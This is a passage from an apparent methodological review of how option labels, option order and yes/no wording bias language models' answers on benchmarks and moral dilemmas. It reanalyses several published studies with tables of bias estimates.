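For the 13B model, the drop after shuffling points to a large position bias, while the small spread without labels points to a weak one. Both results could be right if the two biases depend on each other. Position might affect this model's choices only when the options have labels, or the model might favour a letter only in its usual place. But the groups also used different prompts, which can change results a great deal. For the base version of Llama 2 7B, they report starting values of 8.5 and 23.0 on the same benchmark.

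In Wei and colleagues' Winogrande results, the 7B chat model followed the position and the 13B model followed the label. The 7B model showed the reverse pattern on MMLU.

The evidence therefore supports only a narrower version of Zheng and colleagues' claim. Many of these models favoured certain labels regardless of position, some of them strongly. But the evidence does not show that label bias was generally stronger than position bias, even within one family of models.

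### Symbols with no natural order

Alzahrani and colleagues also tested their two sets of symbols, one common and one rare, which have no alphabetical order for shuffling to break. Before any shuffling, replacing the letters with symbols made selection bias much worse. Average RStd on MMLU was 7.7 with letters, 19.0 with the common symbols and 20.2 with the rare ones. Accuracy fell in every model with both sets. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, fell from 54.5% to 29.9% with the rare symbols, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and its RStd of 39.1 means it gave the same answer to nearly every question. A model that has trouble linking an unfamiliar symbol to the text beside it may default to one symbol or position. If so, the test partly measured difficulty with the format.

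The researchers then ran two kinds of shuffle with the rare symbols on three MMLU subjects. In the first, they shuffled only the texts. Each symbol kept its position, so any change in RStd should be mostly noise, and RStd changed by less than seven points in every model. In the second, they shuffled only the symbols. RStd fell from 41.9 to 12.4 for Phi-2 and from 29.5 to 15.8 for Llama 2 Chat 70B, but it stayed at 22.8 for Yi 6B and rose slightly for Llama 2 7B.

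If these values again compare recall across symbols, the large drops suggest that Phi-2 and Llama 2 Chat 70B had favoured certain symbols partly because of their position in the list. Yi 6B apparently favoured the symbols themselves. The numbers are rough because they come from only about 300 questions in three subjects. With ordinary letters, Llama 2 70B had an RStd of 14.6 on these subjects and 3.2 on the whole of MMLU.

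Alzahrani and colleagues concluded that models always favour some of the symbols and that shuffling changes this bias unpredictably. The experiment does show that models can prefer some labels to others even without familiar letters or an alphabetical order.

### The letter A in survey answers

The best evidence that models favour a letter wherever it stands in the list comes from an appendix to the survey study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. In their main experiment A always came first, but in the appendix they randomised the letters and the order of the answers independently, as in the crossed design. They tested only five families of open models this way: GPT-2, GPT-Neo, MPT, Pythia and LLaMA.

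For each model and question, the researchers drew 3,000 random arrangements. They averaged the model's probabilities once by letter and once by position, then used a statistical test to check whether each average differed from an even split. With two options, the test had at least a 98% chance of detecting a split of 55 to 45.

Most questions showed both letter bias and position bias at a statistically significant level, but letter bias was more common. Position bias declined more with model size, while letter bias remained widespread in models of all sizes. The preference for A also tended to be stronger than the preference for the first option, especially in smaller models. This difference in strength is more useful than how often each bias was significant, because with 3,000 arrangements even a small bias counts as significant.

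The researchers suspected that models favour the label A because English sentences often begin with the word "A". To test this, they replaced the label B with I, which begins sentences even more often. With positions still random, the small models now preferred I to A. A preference for the first position cannot explain this change, because neither letter was first more often than the other. The result also supports word frequency as a cause of label bias, at least in small models.

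The survey questions asked about things a base model doesn't have, such as a sex, an age or health insurance, so the content of the answers did little to offset a preference for a letter. After the researchers averaged over all orders of the answers, the base models' choices were close to uniform. In the terms of the earlier equation, their stance was near zero, as it may be in a close moral comparison.

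Later work sometimes describes the finding too broadly. Didenko and colleagues (2026) cite an "A" preference across 43 models that persists when the order of the options is random. The preference does persist when the answer texts are shuffled, but the letter A itself changed places only in the experiment with the five older families, which did not include GPT-4 or any other commercial model.

### Is any set of labels neutral?

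A set of labels could be neutral in two senses. A model might favour no label in the set, or its preferences between the contents of the options might stay the same when a researcher switches to that set. The evidence for the first kind of neutrality is poor.

Zheng and colleagues tried three alternatives to A, B, C and D with GPT-3.5 Turbo. On MMLU, RStd was 5.5 with the usual letters, 6.8 with lower-case letters, 3.8 with numbers and 8.1 with capitals in brackets. Numbers had the lowest RStd there, but on ARC they tied with lower-case letters at 2.1. Each label stayed in its usual position, so even the lower values could result from a label bias and a position bias that offset each other.

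To look for neutral labels, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues replaced A, B, C and so on with letters of similar frequency in written English, beginning with R, S, N and L, and again randomised letters and positions. Significant letter bias became somewhat less common, but position bias increased substantially in models of all sizes. When no letter had a strong effect, the models' choices depended more on position. Switching to such labels may therefore reduce letter bias but increase position bias.

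The second kind of neutrality has more support. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between outcomes such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They used the choices to estimate each outcome's *utility*, a number that is higher the more the model prefers that outcome. They then repeated this with other pairs of labels, including Red/Blue, Alpha/Beta, 1/2, One/Two, X/Y and C/D. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities correlated strongly across all the label pairs, and the researchers concluded that labels do not significantly affect the models' preferences.

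This doesn't show that the labels had no pull on individual answers. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and combined the results before they estimated the utilities, which is a swap test. Suppose that a model prefers x to y with a stance of 1 in log-odds. With the labels A and B, it has a pull of 2 toward A, printed first. With X and Y, it has an equally strong pull toward Y, printed second. Its probabilities of choosing x would be:

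| Labels | x printed first | x printed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/B | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| X/Y | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.61 |

The averages are identical, so the two sets of labels would give the same utilities and a perfect correlation. Yet when x comes first, the model chooses it 95% of the time with one set and 27% with the other. Even if the biases differed in strength, the ranking would usually not change, because averaging the two orders weakens a preference but does not reverse it.

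The range of outcomes also makes a high correlation easier to reach. The listed examples run from an asteroid that devastates the Earth to a gift of $500,000, and no plausible label effect would reverse the comparison between those two. Labels would matter mainly for outcomes of nearly equal value, and small changes among those barely affect a correlation over the whole list.

The experiment does support the more modest conclusion that, for these two models, the stance seems to depend little on the choice of labels. "Red" and "Blue" might have brought political associations into the choice, and "One" might have suggested a higher rank than "Two". If such associations had strongly favoured particular outcomes, swapping the contents would not have cancelled them, and the utilities would have changed. This result helps researchers only if they balance the order and average the answers, rather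 than asking each question once.

*Utility Engineering* reports that, where the models had no clear preference across the two orders, GPT-4o's individual answers often leaned toward A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's strongly favoured B. For example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. In both orders, it chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000.

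Mazeika and colleagues interpret the repeated "A" as the model's way of expressing indifference when it has to pick a letter. They point out that utilities predict a model's choices better when the two orders are averaged, which turns an "A" in both orders into an even split. But averaging would also improve the predictions if the model had an ordinary bias toward "A", because it cancels any constant bias. Such a bias would also produce the pattern with the car, since it would decide the answer when the model's preference is weak but not when it is strong. The results therefore don't show whether GPT-4o uses "A" to signal indifference or is simply biased toward it.

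They also don't show that the bias is toward a letter. Option A was always printed first, so GPT-4o may have favoured the first position and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the last.

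## What have labels and option order done to findings about moral choices?

The Moral Machine is an online experiment that collected about 40 million human judgments about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. In 2024 Kazuhiro Takemoto put similar dilemmas to language models. Each prompt labelled one outcome "Case 1" and the other "Case 2", and the model had to answer with one of those labels. Takemoto reported that most models, like most people, spared humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) re-examined the study and found that the moral content of an option was tied to whether it appeared as Case 1 or Case 2.

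### Three to one in Case 1

Takemoto scored each model on nine dimensions, such as age and number of lives. Each score is the difference in how often the model spared two kinds of character. A score of +0.50 for number of lives means the model spared the larger group 50 percentage points more often than the smaller one. The score measures a moral preference only if both groups appear equally often in each case.

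When Oh and Demberg ran Takemoto's code, the option favoring the larger group was Case 1 in 6,256 dilemmas and Case 2 in 2,086. Pets, elderly people, people of high status, fit people and men were also in Case 1 about three-quarters of the time. In dilemmas between passengers and pedestrians, passengers were always in one case and pedestrians in the other.

A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore spare the larger group in 75% of these dilemmas and the smaller group in 25%, for a score of +0.50. A model that always answered "Case 2" would score −0.50, even though neither model's answers would depend on group size.

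Oh and Demberg regenerated the dilemmas so that each attribute was equally likely to fall under either case. The model that always answers "Case 1" would now score about −0.02. Two versions of OLMo, an open model, chose Case 2 in 99.0% and 95.8% of the balanced dilemmas. Most of their scores were near zero, and their one clear preference was for passengers over pedestrians. The first version chose Case 1 in 237 dilemmas of this kind and spared the passengers in all of them. This preference was therefore still detectable in the balanced data despite a very strong slot bias.

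Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had clearer preferences on several dimensions, but many of these differed substantially from the ones Takemoto had reported. GPT-4 still chose Case 2 in 59% of dilemmas and Case 1 in 33%. Balancing the contents across the two cases keeps this difference from looking like a moral preference. But because Case 2 always came second, balancing cannot show whether GPT-4 favoured the label "Case 2" or the second position.

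### From "Case 1" to "(A)"

Oh and Demberg also replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", without changing the texts or their order. They first did this on the unbalanced data with the 7B Llama 2 chat model. With the original labels, the model chose Case 1 in 53% of its valid answers. With the new labels, it nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and almost all of its apparent moral preferences reversed.

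The imbalance alone would produce such a reversal, since a model that always chooses the second slot scores about −0.50 wherever the first slot holds the favoured group three times out of four. The imbalance explains much less of the original result, because a 53% lean toward Case 1 would by itself produce a score of only 0.03 for number of lives. Any larger preference under the original labels needs another explanation.

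Changing the labels does not isolate label bias, because a new label format could alter the position bias π as well as the label bias λ. In Brucks and Toubia's study, for example, GPT-4's pull toward the first option grew after symbols replaced letters. Llama 2 might have had a pull toward the letter B or a stronger pull toward the second option. The number of invalid answers also changed, so the two sets of scores rest on different dilemmas. The experiment does show that the pull of a slot depends on how the prompt labels it.

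Two other variants come closer to separating the biases. Oh and Demberg exchanged only the labels in one and only the texts in the other. The table gives the percentage of balanced dilemmas in which the model's choice between the two outcomes changed from the original prompt.

| Model | New separator only | Labels exchanged | Texts exchanged | (A)/(B) labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 25.4 | 65.0 | 51.7 | 53.2 |
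| Mistral 7B | 11.5 | 10.0 | 78.2 | 38.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.2 | 38.8 | 43.1 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.9 | 36.7 | 19.3 | 19.8 |

The first column is a rough baseline. Its prompt only added double bars between the parts, and because the models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.6, some choices would have changed even with an identical prompt. Compared with that baseline, the (A)/(B) labels had a large effect on Mistral 7B and a modest one on Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 70B.

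For Mistral 7B, exchanging the labels made no more difference than the new separator, while exchanging the texts changed 78% of choices, so the model was following position. Oh and Demberg interpret the same numbers as a preference for a specific label, but such a preference should also have changed the model's choices when the labels were exchanged. For Llama 3.1 70B, exchanging the labels changed more choices than exchanging the texts did. This would be expected if a label bias and a position bias partly offset each other when Case 1 comes first. The unusual order, with Case 2 on top, may also have contributed.

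Averaging over many prompt variants can hide position bias. Oh and Demberg conclude that Mistral 7B favours humans over pets, because on average only about 36% of its answers in those dilemmas flipped. They counted an answer as flipped unless the model made the same choice on the original prompt and on two variants of it, one with each set of labels. Guessing would give 75% on this measure. But six of the seven kinds of variant kept the texts in their original order, so a model that follows position would look consistent on them. When the texts swapped places, 87% of the answers flipped, which gives no evidence that the model prefers humans. The preference for saving more lives has slightly better support, since 65% of those answers flipped when the texts swapped places.

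Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer under all 16 prompts for only 12.6% of dilemmas, and the smaller models were far less consistent. These data are not enough to support Oh and Demberg's inference that the models lack the capability for moral reasoning in dilemmas. If each of the 15 variants independently changed 10% of answers, as sampling might, only 21% of dilemmas would keep one answer throughout. Oh and Demberg also report high accuracy on questions with an obvious answer, such as whether to kill three pedestrians or spare them. Models with real but weak stances would behave in much the same way if slot bias and random sampling sometimes changed their answers.

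### Averaging over forms of the question

An earlier survey, *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, had already balanced the order of its options. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues created the MoralChoice scenarios for it and put them to 28 models in 2023. They asked each question using three templates (A/B, Repeat and Compare), with the two actions in both orders, making six forms. They sampled five or ten answers to each form and averaged the model's probability of choosing an action across all six.

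For the lettered template, this is a swap test, which cancels slot bias but doesn't show whether the bias comes from the labels or their positions. Using several templates keeps the result from depending on one format.

Scherrer and colleagues also measured how consistent a model is across the forms. They compared the probabilities under each form with the average, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Consistency is 1 minus the mean divergence. Alongside it they report the entropy of the choices under a single form, which is 0 for a certain choice and 1 for an even split. Three imaginary models show why both are needed, if each behaves the same way under every template:

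| Model | Chance of choosing x, printed first | Chance of choosing x, printed second | Average | Entropy per form | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always chooses the first slot | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Chooses the first slot 85% of the time | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

All three models have the same average, so an even average could result from indecision or slot bias. Scherrer and colleagues set their thresholds at a consistency of 0.6 and an entropy of 0.7, so the third model would count as both consistent and certain, although the content never affects its choices.

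Most models in the survey averaged a fairly even split between the options in the high-ambiguity scenarios, which Scherrer and colleagues describe as uncertainty. Some of that uncertainty may be slot bias. Seven models, including GPT-4, Claude 1.3 and Google's PaLM 2, instead typically averaged an 80/20 split. These preferences are the survey's most secure finding, because slot bias cannot produce them when balancing the option order pulls a slot-driven choice toward 50/50. The choices of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and two Claude models correlated at 0.75 or higher across the ambiguous scenarios.

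A low consistency score does not show what caused it. Three small OpenAI models scored low even when one action was clearly better. Scherrer and colleagues read these models' answers and found that they varied with both the order of the options and the template.

### Exchanging labels, texts and whole lines

Zhou, Guo and colleagues, in *Unveiling the Bias Impact on Symmetric Moral Consistency of Large Language Models*, put the MoralChoice scenarios to 12 models and varied the labels as well. They define symmetric moral consistency as the ability to give the same response to a moral question with two actions after parts of the question are swapped or reworded. Their three tests only rearrange the options of the original prompt, by swapping the texts, the labels, or whole lines with their labels attached. Wei and colleagues made the same changes to Winogrande questions. Together with the original,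 the three rearranged prompts cover all four prompts of the crossed design.

Each score is the percentage of scenarios in which the model chooses the same action before and after the change. A model that follows position keeps its choice when only the labels trade places, while a model that follows the label keeps it when the whole lines move. (Zhou and colleagues call the second tendency "selection bias", which here means label bias.) These are some of their results for the high-ambiguity scenarios, with the labels A and B:

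| Model | Texts exchanged | Labels exchanged | Lines moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 31.9 | 88.2 | 39.6 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 18.7 | 10.7 | 90.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.2 | 50.7 | 86.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 75.7 | 88.1 | 65.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 40.9 | 51.3 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 85.7 | 88.8 | 88.5 |

Gemma 2B mostly followed position, while Llama 2 Chat 13B mostly followed the label, as it did on Winogrande. Mistral 7B followed the label more than the position, although a Mistral 7B model had followed position when Oh and Demberg labelled the options Case 1 and Case 2. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed little of either bias. The letters used also mattered. When the labels were swapped, Microsoft's Phi-2 kept its choice in 77% of ambiguous scenarios with A and B, but in 41% with C and D.

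Swapping the texts changed the models' choices much more often when the two options were close. Across the 12 models, the choice stayed the same in an average of 87% of low-ambiguity scenarios but only 52% of high-ambiguity ones.

A swap test can miss large biases. In low-ambiguity scenarios, GPT-3.5 Turbo kept its choice 90.8% of the time when the texts were swapped and 98.3% when the whole lines were swapped, but only 46.6% when the labels were swapped. Two biases, one toward the letter A and one toward the second line, would explain this pattern. They oppose each other when A comes first, but when B comes first they both favour the action labelled A, which is then on the second line. Confusion at the unusual order is a less likely explanation, because swapping the lines also puts B first and rarely changed the choice. The two-bias explanation assumes that the better action came first in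 the original prompts, as it does in the MoralChoice data.

The summary measures that Zhou and colleagues build from these scores are harder to trust. Their measure of position bias adds up how far the other two scores diverge from the score for exchanged labels, and their measure of label bias does the same from the score for moved lines. But each measure is affected by both biases. Suppose a model has no position bias but a strong label bias, which gives it scores of 10%, 10% and 90%. The formulas then give about 3.5 for label bias and 1.8 for position bias. Zhou and colleagues find high values of both for the 13B and 70B Llama 2 models and call the reason unclear. The formulas may be part of the reason, because both models' raw scores in ambiguous scenarios look like label bias almost alone.

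Zhou and colleagues then use the measures to correct the consistency scores, and report averages of 60.7% for high-ambiguity and 84.8% for low-ambiguity scenarios. Both biases lower the score for exchanged texts, so the correction should raise it. As printed, the formula multiplies the score by 1 minus a tenth of the sum of the two biases, which lowers it further, so the raw scores are better evidence.

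### Trolley problems without labels

Some moral comparisons are less sensitive to labels and option order. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) gave 19 models dilemmas in 107 languages, based on the Moral Machine. They listed the two groups as bullet points without labels, in both orders, and began the model's answer with a sentence ending "it should save...", so that the model had to name a group.

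Jin and colleagues report the percentage of answers that spare one group over another on six dimensions, including humans over pets and the young over the old. The options have no labels, so the results don't measure label bias, and combining the two option orders cancels position bias in the average.

A percentage of 0 or 100 means that the order of the groups never decided the choice, because any pair decided by order would have contributed one answer of each kind. GPT-4o mini spared humans over pets 100% of the time, and its preferences on the other dimensions tended toward the same extremes. Its stance was evidently much stronger than any position bias.

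Percentages near 50% are ambiguous, because a model that always named the first group would score exactly 50% on every dimension. Llama 3.1 70B's answers matched human judgments most closely, largely because its percentages were less extreme. But the percentages alone don't show whether its choices varied with the people in the dilemma or with their order.

Jin and colleagues also paraphrased the prompts in 14 languages for two Llama 3 models. Two paraphrases of the same prompt led to the same answer 81% of the time, so wording alone could change a fair number of choices in a format without labels.

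### "Yes or No" and "No or Yes"

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) reported that an OpenAI reasoning model gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o to the trolley problem and to the footbridge problem, in which the only way to save five people is to push someone to their death. Their prompts asked "Should I pull the lever?" and requested an answer of "Yes or No". Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the study with four models and added a version that asked for "No or Yes". He collected 100 answers from each model to each version.

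| Model | Trolley: Yes | Footbridge: Yes | Footbridge: No | Footbridge: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 → 14 | 0 → 0 | 97 or more in both | almost none |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 → 88 | 7 → 0 | 93 or more in both | almost none |
| o3-mini | 100 → 100 | 2 → 2 | 12 → 46 | 86 → 52 |
| o3 | 86 → 94 | 5 → 6 | 40 → 66 | 55 → 28 |

The percentages of "Yes" changed little. The largest shift was GPT-4o mini's drop from 100% to 88% on the trolley problem. But on the footbridge problem, the two reasoning models refused much less often when "No" came first, and most of the former refusals became "No". A study that discarded refusals would find a different effect. For example, o3-mini's share of "Yes" would fall from 14% to 4%, even though the model said "Yes" to 2 of 100 prompts in each order.

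Himmelreich changed the order of the answer words but not their meanings. "Yes" always endorsed pulling the lever or pushing the person, so the design can reveal an effect of order but cannot distinguish a bias toward the word "Yes" from a utilitarian stance. There is reason to suspect that GPT-4o mini favored the word, because it answered "Yes" to every version of the trolley question, including one in which Himmelreich had reversed the meanings of "Yes" and "No".

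Other changes affected the answers far more than the word order did. When the question became "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?", GPT-4o's "Yes" answers rose from 14% to 99%. Its answers also varied by date, as it had answered "Yes" to the original trolley prompt 30% of the time nine days earlier. Himmelreich collected the answers for both word orders on the same day, so this drift probably does not explain the differences between them.

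### What remains unidentified

| Study | What varied | What stayed tied | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and Demberg, balanced data | Which content was in which case | Case 1 and first position | Preferences between contents, and slot bias |
| Oh and Demberg, (A)/(B) | Label format | First label and first position | That slot bias depends on the format |
| Scherrer and colleagues | Order and template | Letter and position | Average preference between actions |
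| Zhou and colleagues | Labels, texts and lines | Nothing across the four prompts | Which change alters more choices |
| Jin and colleagues | Order of unlabelled groups | No labels to vary | Preferences without label bias |
| Himmelreich | Order of "Yes" and "No" | Answer word and verdict | Effect of word order |

None of these studies reports the sizes of label bias and position bias separately. Zhou and colleagues came closest, since they asked each question in all four arrangements, but they report how many choices changed rather than how far the log-odds shifted. The number of changed choices also depends on how strongly the model prefers one option. A bias of constant size would change the choice in a larger share of the ambiguous scenarios than of the clear ones, so the greater inconsistency in ambiguous scenarios does not show that either bias was stronger there. The four sets of first-token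 probabilities that Zhou and colleagues computed for the open models would be enough to calculate c, λ and π for each scenario.

These studies also don't show how much of a "Yes" comes from the word and how much from the verdict, which requires a design like Huang's. They compare each pair of options in isolation, so they don't show whether the changed choices would create cycles in a ranking, which would bear on the work of Wasson and colleagues. The newest model in the six experiments is an April 2025 version of o3, and the only label or order change tested on the reasoning models was reversing two answer words.

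## How much of a moral verdict comes from the answer word, the label and the position?

A lean toward "no" in a yes/no question is harder to interpret than a lean toward the label B, because "no" also expresses a verdict. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that several language models tended to answer "no" to moral questions even after a rewording that reversed what "no" recommended.

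*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes four studies. The first gave 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems about cooperation to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and 285 people. In the dilemmas, which included whether to allow a medically assisted suicide, the models recommended inaction more often than the people did. This tendency, called *omission bias*, is easy to confuse with a bias toward "no", since answering "no" to "Should I act?" also recommends inaction.

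The second study, with 474 new participants, therefore used logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas. The models still leaned toward "no", while people's answers stayed fairly stable. In an abstract of an earlier version, Cheung and colleagues make an exception for GPT-4o. The third study found the same lean in everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum. The fourth compared three versions of Llama 3.1: one trained as a chat assistant, one without that training, and Centaur, which was trained on data from psychology experiments. Only the chat assistant showed the bias, so training as an assistant may have introduced it, at least in this family of models.

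Reversing a question can show that a model is inconsistent, but not why. Suppose we ask "Should the doctor give the drug?" and then "Should the doctor withhold the drug?", adding "Answer yes or no" each time. A model that says "no" to both has contradicted itself. It may favour the word "no", the option printed last, or the negative verdict, meaning that it tends to reject whatever the question proposes. Any of these biases could produce both answers.

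### Crossing the question with the printed order

Huang took 19 dilemmas word for word from Cheung and colleagues, adapted a twentieth, and wrote new closing questions. Half of the questions ask "Do you APPROVE" of an action, and the other half use "OPPOSE" instead. The choice of verb is the question's *polarity*. A model endorses the action by answering "yes" to an "APPROVE" question or "no" to an "OPPOSE" question.

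Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses the action when "yes" endorses it, and p₋ the probability that it does so when "no" endorses it. Each pair of questions gives two numbers:

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and b = p₊ − p₋.

The first, z, is the stance shown by the yes/no answers, from −1 (always against the action) to +1 (always for it). The second, b, is the effect of polarity. It equals the share of "yes" answers minus the share of "no" answers, averaged over the two polarities, so a negative b means a pull toward "no". If a model says "yes" to 30% of the approve questions and "no" to 80% of the oppose questions, z is 0.1 and b is −0.5. On average, this model says "yes" 25% of the time and "no" 75% of the time.

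To bring in position, Huang asks each question with both "yes or no" and "no or yes". If b₁ is the contrast with "yes" first and b₂ the contrast with "no" first, then

word = (b₁ + b₂) / 2 and position = (b₁ − b₂) / 2.

The two parts add up to b₁, the contrast that an ordinary "yes or no" prompt produces. This split is simple arithmetic, so unlike the log-odds model of the crossed design, it requires no assumption about how the biases combine. A negative position part means that the model favors the word printed last. The word part doesn't separate a preference for the word "no" from any preference for the negative verdict, because "no" expresses that verdict in every prompt.

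The revised version of the paper covers ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 23 configurations, which differ mainly in how much the models reason before answering. It uses 1,353,104 model calls, including those for the ratings and other tasks. The yes/no questions came in 12 wordings. Two dilemmas about a vet drew refusals from some models, so the main results use the other 18. The table gives results for models without reasoning, except Gemini 3 Flash, which reasoned at a high setting. The last column is the word part minus the position part. Because of rounding, the parts may not add up exactly to the totals.

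| Model | "Yes or no" contrast | Word | Position | "No or yes" contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.48 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | −0.07 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | −0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.27 | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.15 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.06 |
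| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.03 | −0.06 | +0.03 | −0.09 |

Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to about 95% of the "yes or no" questions, whether they asked about approving or opposing. Printing "no" first lowered that to about 74%, so most of its bias did not depend on order. Haiku 4.5 also had a large bias in the usual order, but almost none when "no" came first. Its word bias and position bias added up in the usual order and offset each other when the order was reversed.

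The figures for Sonnet 4.5 come from only 736 of 1,728 sets of four prompts, because Huang uses a set only if the model gave a usable answer to all four. Unusable answers were also more common when "no" came first. The bias is too large to have been created by these exclusions, but the split between word and position may be somewhat off.

For all models, the number of dilemmas limits the precision more than the number of calls. The 18 dilemmas come from only 12 stories, some of which appear in two or three versions, such as one about acting and one about failing to act. Huang's 95% intervals treat the 18 dilemmas as independent and are not adjusted for multiple comparisons, though the main results include 276 estimates. About 14 of those intervals would exclude zero by chance alone, and 139 do. In a simulation based on the same data, the intervals contained the true value about 90% of the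 time rather than 95%. The largest biases are too large for these problems to explain, but an interval that barely excludes zero is weak evidence. The paper is a single-author preprint, but a package with the complete answers lets others recompute the estimates.

Repeating each prompt more often would not have helped much. In the first version of the paper, the models that followed the format well gave the same answer in every repetition of a prompt in 82% to 92% of cases. But for 15% to 50% of the dilemmas, at least two equivalent forms of the question led to opposite majority verdicts.

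### Replacing yes and no with labels

To separate the word from the verdict, Huang gives the model a key in which arbitrary labels stand for "yes" and "no". For the letters A and B there are four keys:

| Answer key in the prompt | Printed first | "A" means |
|---|---|---|
| A for yes or B for no | A | yes |
| B for yes or A for no | B | no |
| B for no or A for yes | B | yes |
| A for no or B for yes | A | no |

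Each key appears with both the approve and the oppose question, which makes eight prompts per dilemma. Three averages over these prompts separate the effects of the answer word, the label and the position. *Verdict attachment* is the share of answers that mean "yes" minus the share that mean "no". The label pull is the share of A answers minus the share of B answers, and the position pull is the share of answers that name the first-printed label minus the share that name the last. A model that always answered A would have a label pull of 1 and no verdict attachment, because A means "yes" in half of the prompts. The model's stance on the action also cancels out, because a model that favours the action should say "yes" to approving it and "no" to opposing it.

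The next table gives the estimates for three label pairs, always in the order A/B, 1/2, +/−. A negative label pull is toward B, 2 or −. The models have the same settings as before.

| Model | Verdict attachment | Label pull | Position pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.04, −0.13, +0.07 | −0.40, −0.23, −0.21 | −0.08, −0.13, −0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.04, −0.09, +0.10 | −0.05, +0.06, −0.43 | −0.15, −0.07, −0.20 |
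| Claude Opus 5 | +0.05, −0.02, +0.14 | −0.32, +0.01, −0.31 | +0.09, −0.01, +0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.01, 0.00, +0.10 | −0.10, −0.05, −0.19 | +0.01, 0.00, +0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.26, +0.25, −0.10 | −0.07, −0.01, +0.25 | −0.22, −0.23, +0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.10, +0.08, +0.12 | +0.06, +0.02, −0.15 | −0.04, −0.02, −0.04 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.22, +0.22, +0.31 | −0.08, −0.12, −0.05 | +0.07, −0.03, −0.11 |
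| GPT-5.6-Luna | +0.42, +0.38, +0.39 | −0.12, −0.19, +0.03 | −0.07, −0.08, −0.07 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02, −0.04, −0.02 | −0.02, −0.01, +0.01 | −0.02, −0.02, −0.02 |

These results measure label bias in recent models with both position and meaning balanced, which the older experiments on exam and survey questions could not do. Opus 5 answered B in about 66% of the prompts with letters, regardless of B's position or meaning. It had no such preference when the labels were the numbers 1 and 2. Sonnet 5 instead favored the label printed last, choosing it about 61% of the time with letters and with numbers, but not with plus and minus signs.

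These averages can hide interactions. For Sonnet 4.6 with the plus and minus signs, verdict attachment averaged +0.10, but it was about −0.11 when "+" came first and +0.31 when "−" came first.

### Two opposite cases

Sonnet 4.5 said "no" to nearly everything, yet its verdict attachment with A and B is close to zero (+0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to +0.17). If it had a general tendency to reject what a question proposes, it should also have favoured whichever letter meant "no", but it mostly favoured B. The simplest reading is that it favoured the word "no" itself and, more weakly, the last position. The estimate of −0.13 with 1 and 2 is also compatible with a small tendency to reject.

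Saying "no" to both questions need not be a bias, because a person can honestly neither approve nor oppose an action. Huang acknowledges that forced yes/no answers cannot fully rule this out, but gives two main reasons to doubt it. First, when the models answered in their own words, they committed to one course of action in 97.5% of responses. Second, a neutral model should keep choosing the negative verdict when letters replace the words, but Sonnet 4.5 did not. The second reason is stronger because only the answer format changes. However, the A/B estimate for Sonnet 4.5 covers only 11 of the 18 dilemmas. If the model failed to give a usable letter mainly where it was neutral, the comparison would miss those cases.

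GPT-5.6-Luna shows the reverse pattern. Its contrast in the usual "yes or no" prompt is only −0.08, but with letters as labels it chose the verdict that meant "yes" in about 71% of prompts, a verdict attachment of +0.42. Its answers therefore often amounted to both approving and opposing the same action. Huang tested Luna with five pairs of labels at three levels of reasoning, and all 15 estimates of verdict attachment were positive, from +0.16 to +0.42.

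The ordinary yes/no question may not show this lean toward "yes" because Luna favors both the affirmative verdict and the word "no", and the two biases offset each other. Results from two other label pairs, the Chinese words for yes and no and the English phrases "I do" and "I do not", count against this explanation. In prompts where the affirmative label kept its natural meaning of "yes", Luna's lean toward "yes" was about +0.38 with the Chinese words and +0.49 with the English phrases. A bias toward negative words should have reduced these figures. Luna may instead lean toward "yes" only when it has to use a key to translate its verdict into a label. The data do not settle which explanation is right, because the bias could be specific to the English word "no".

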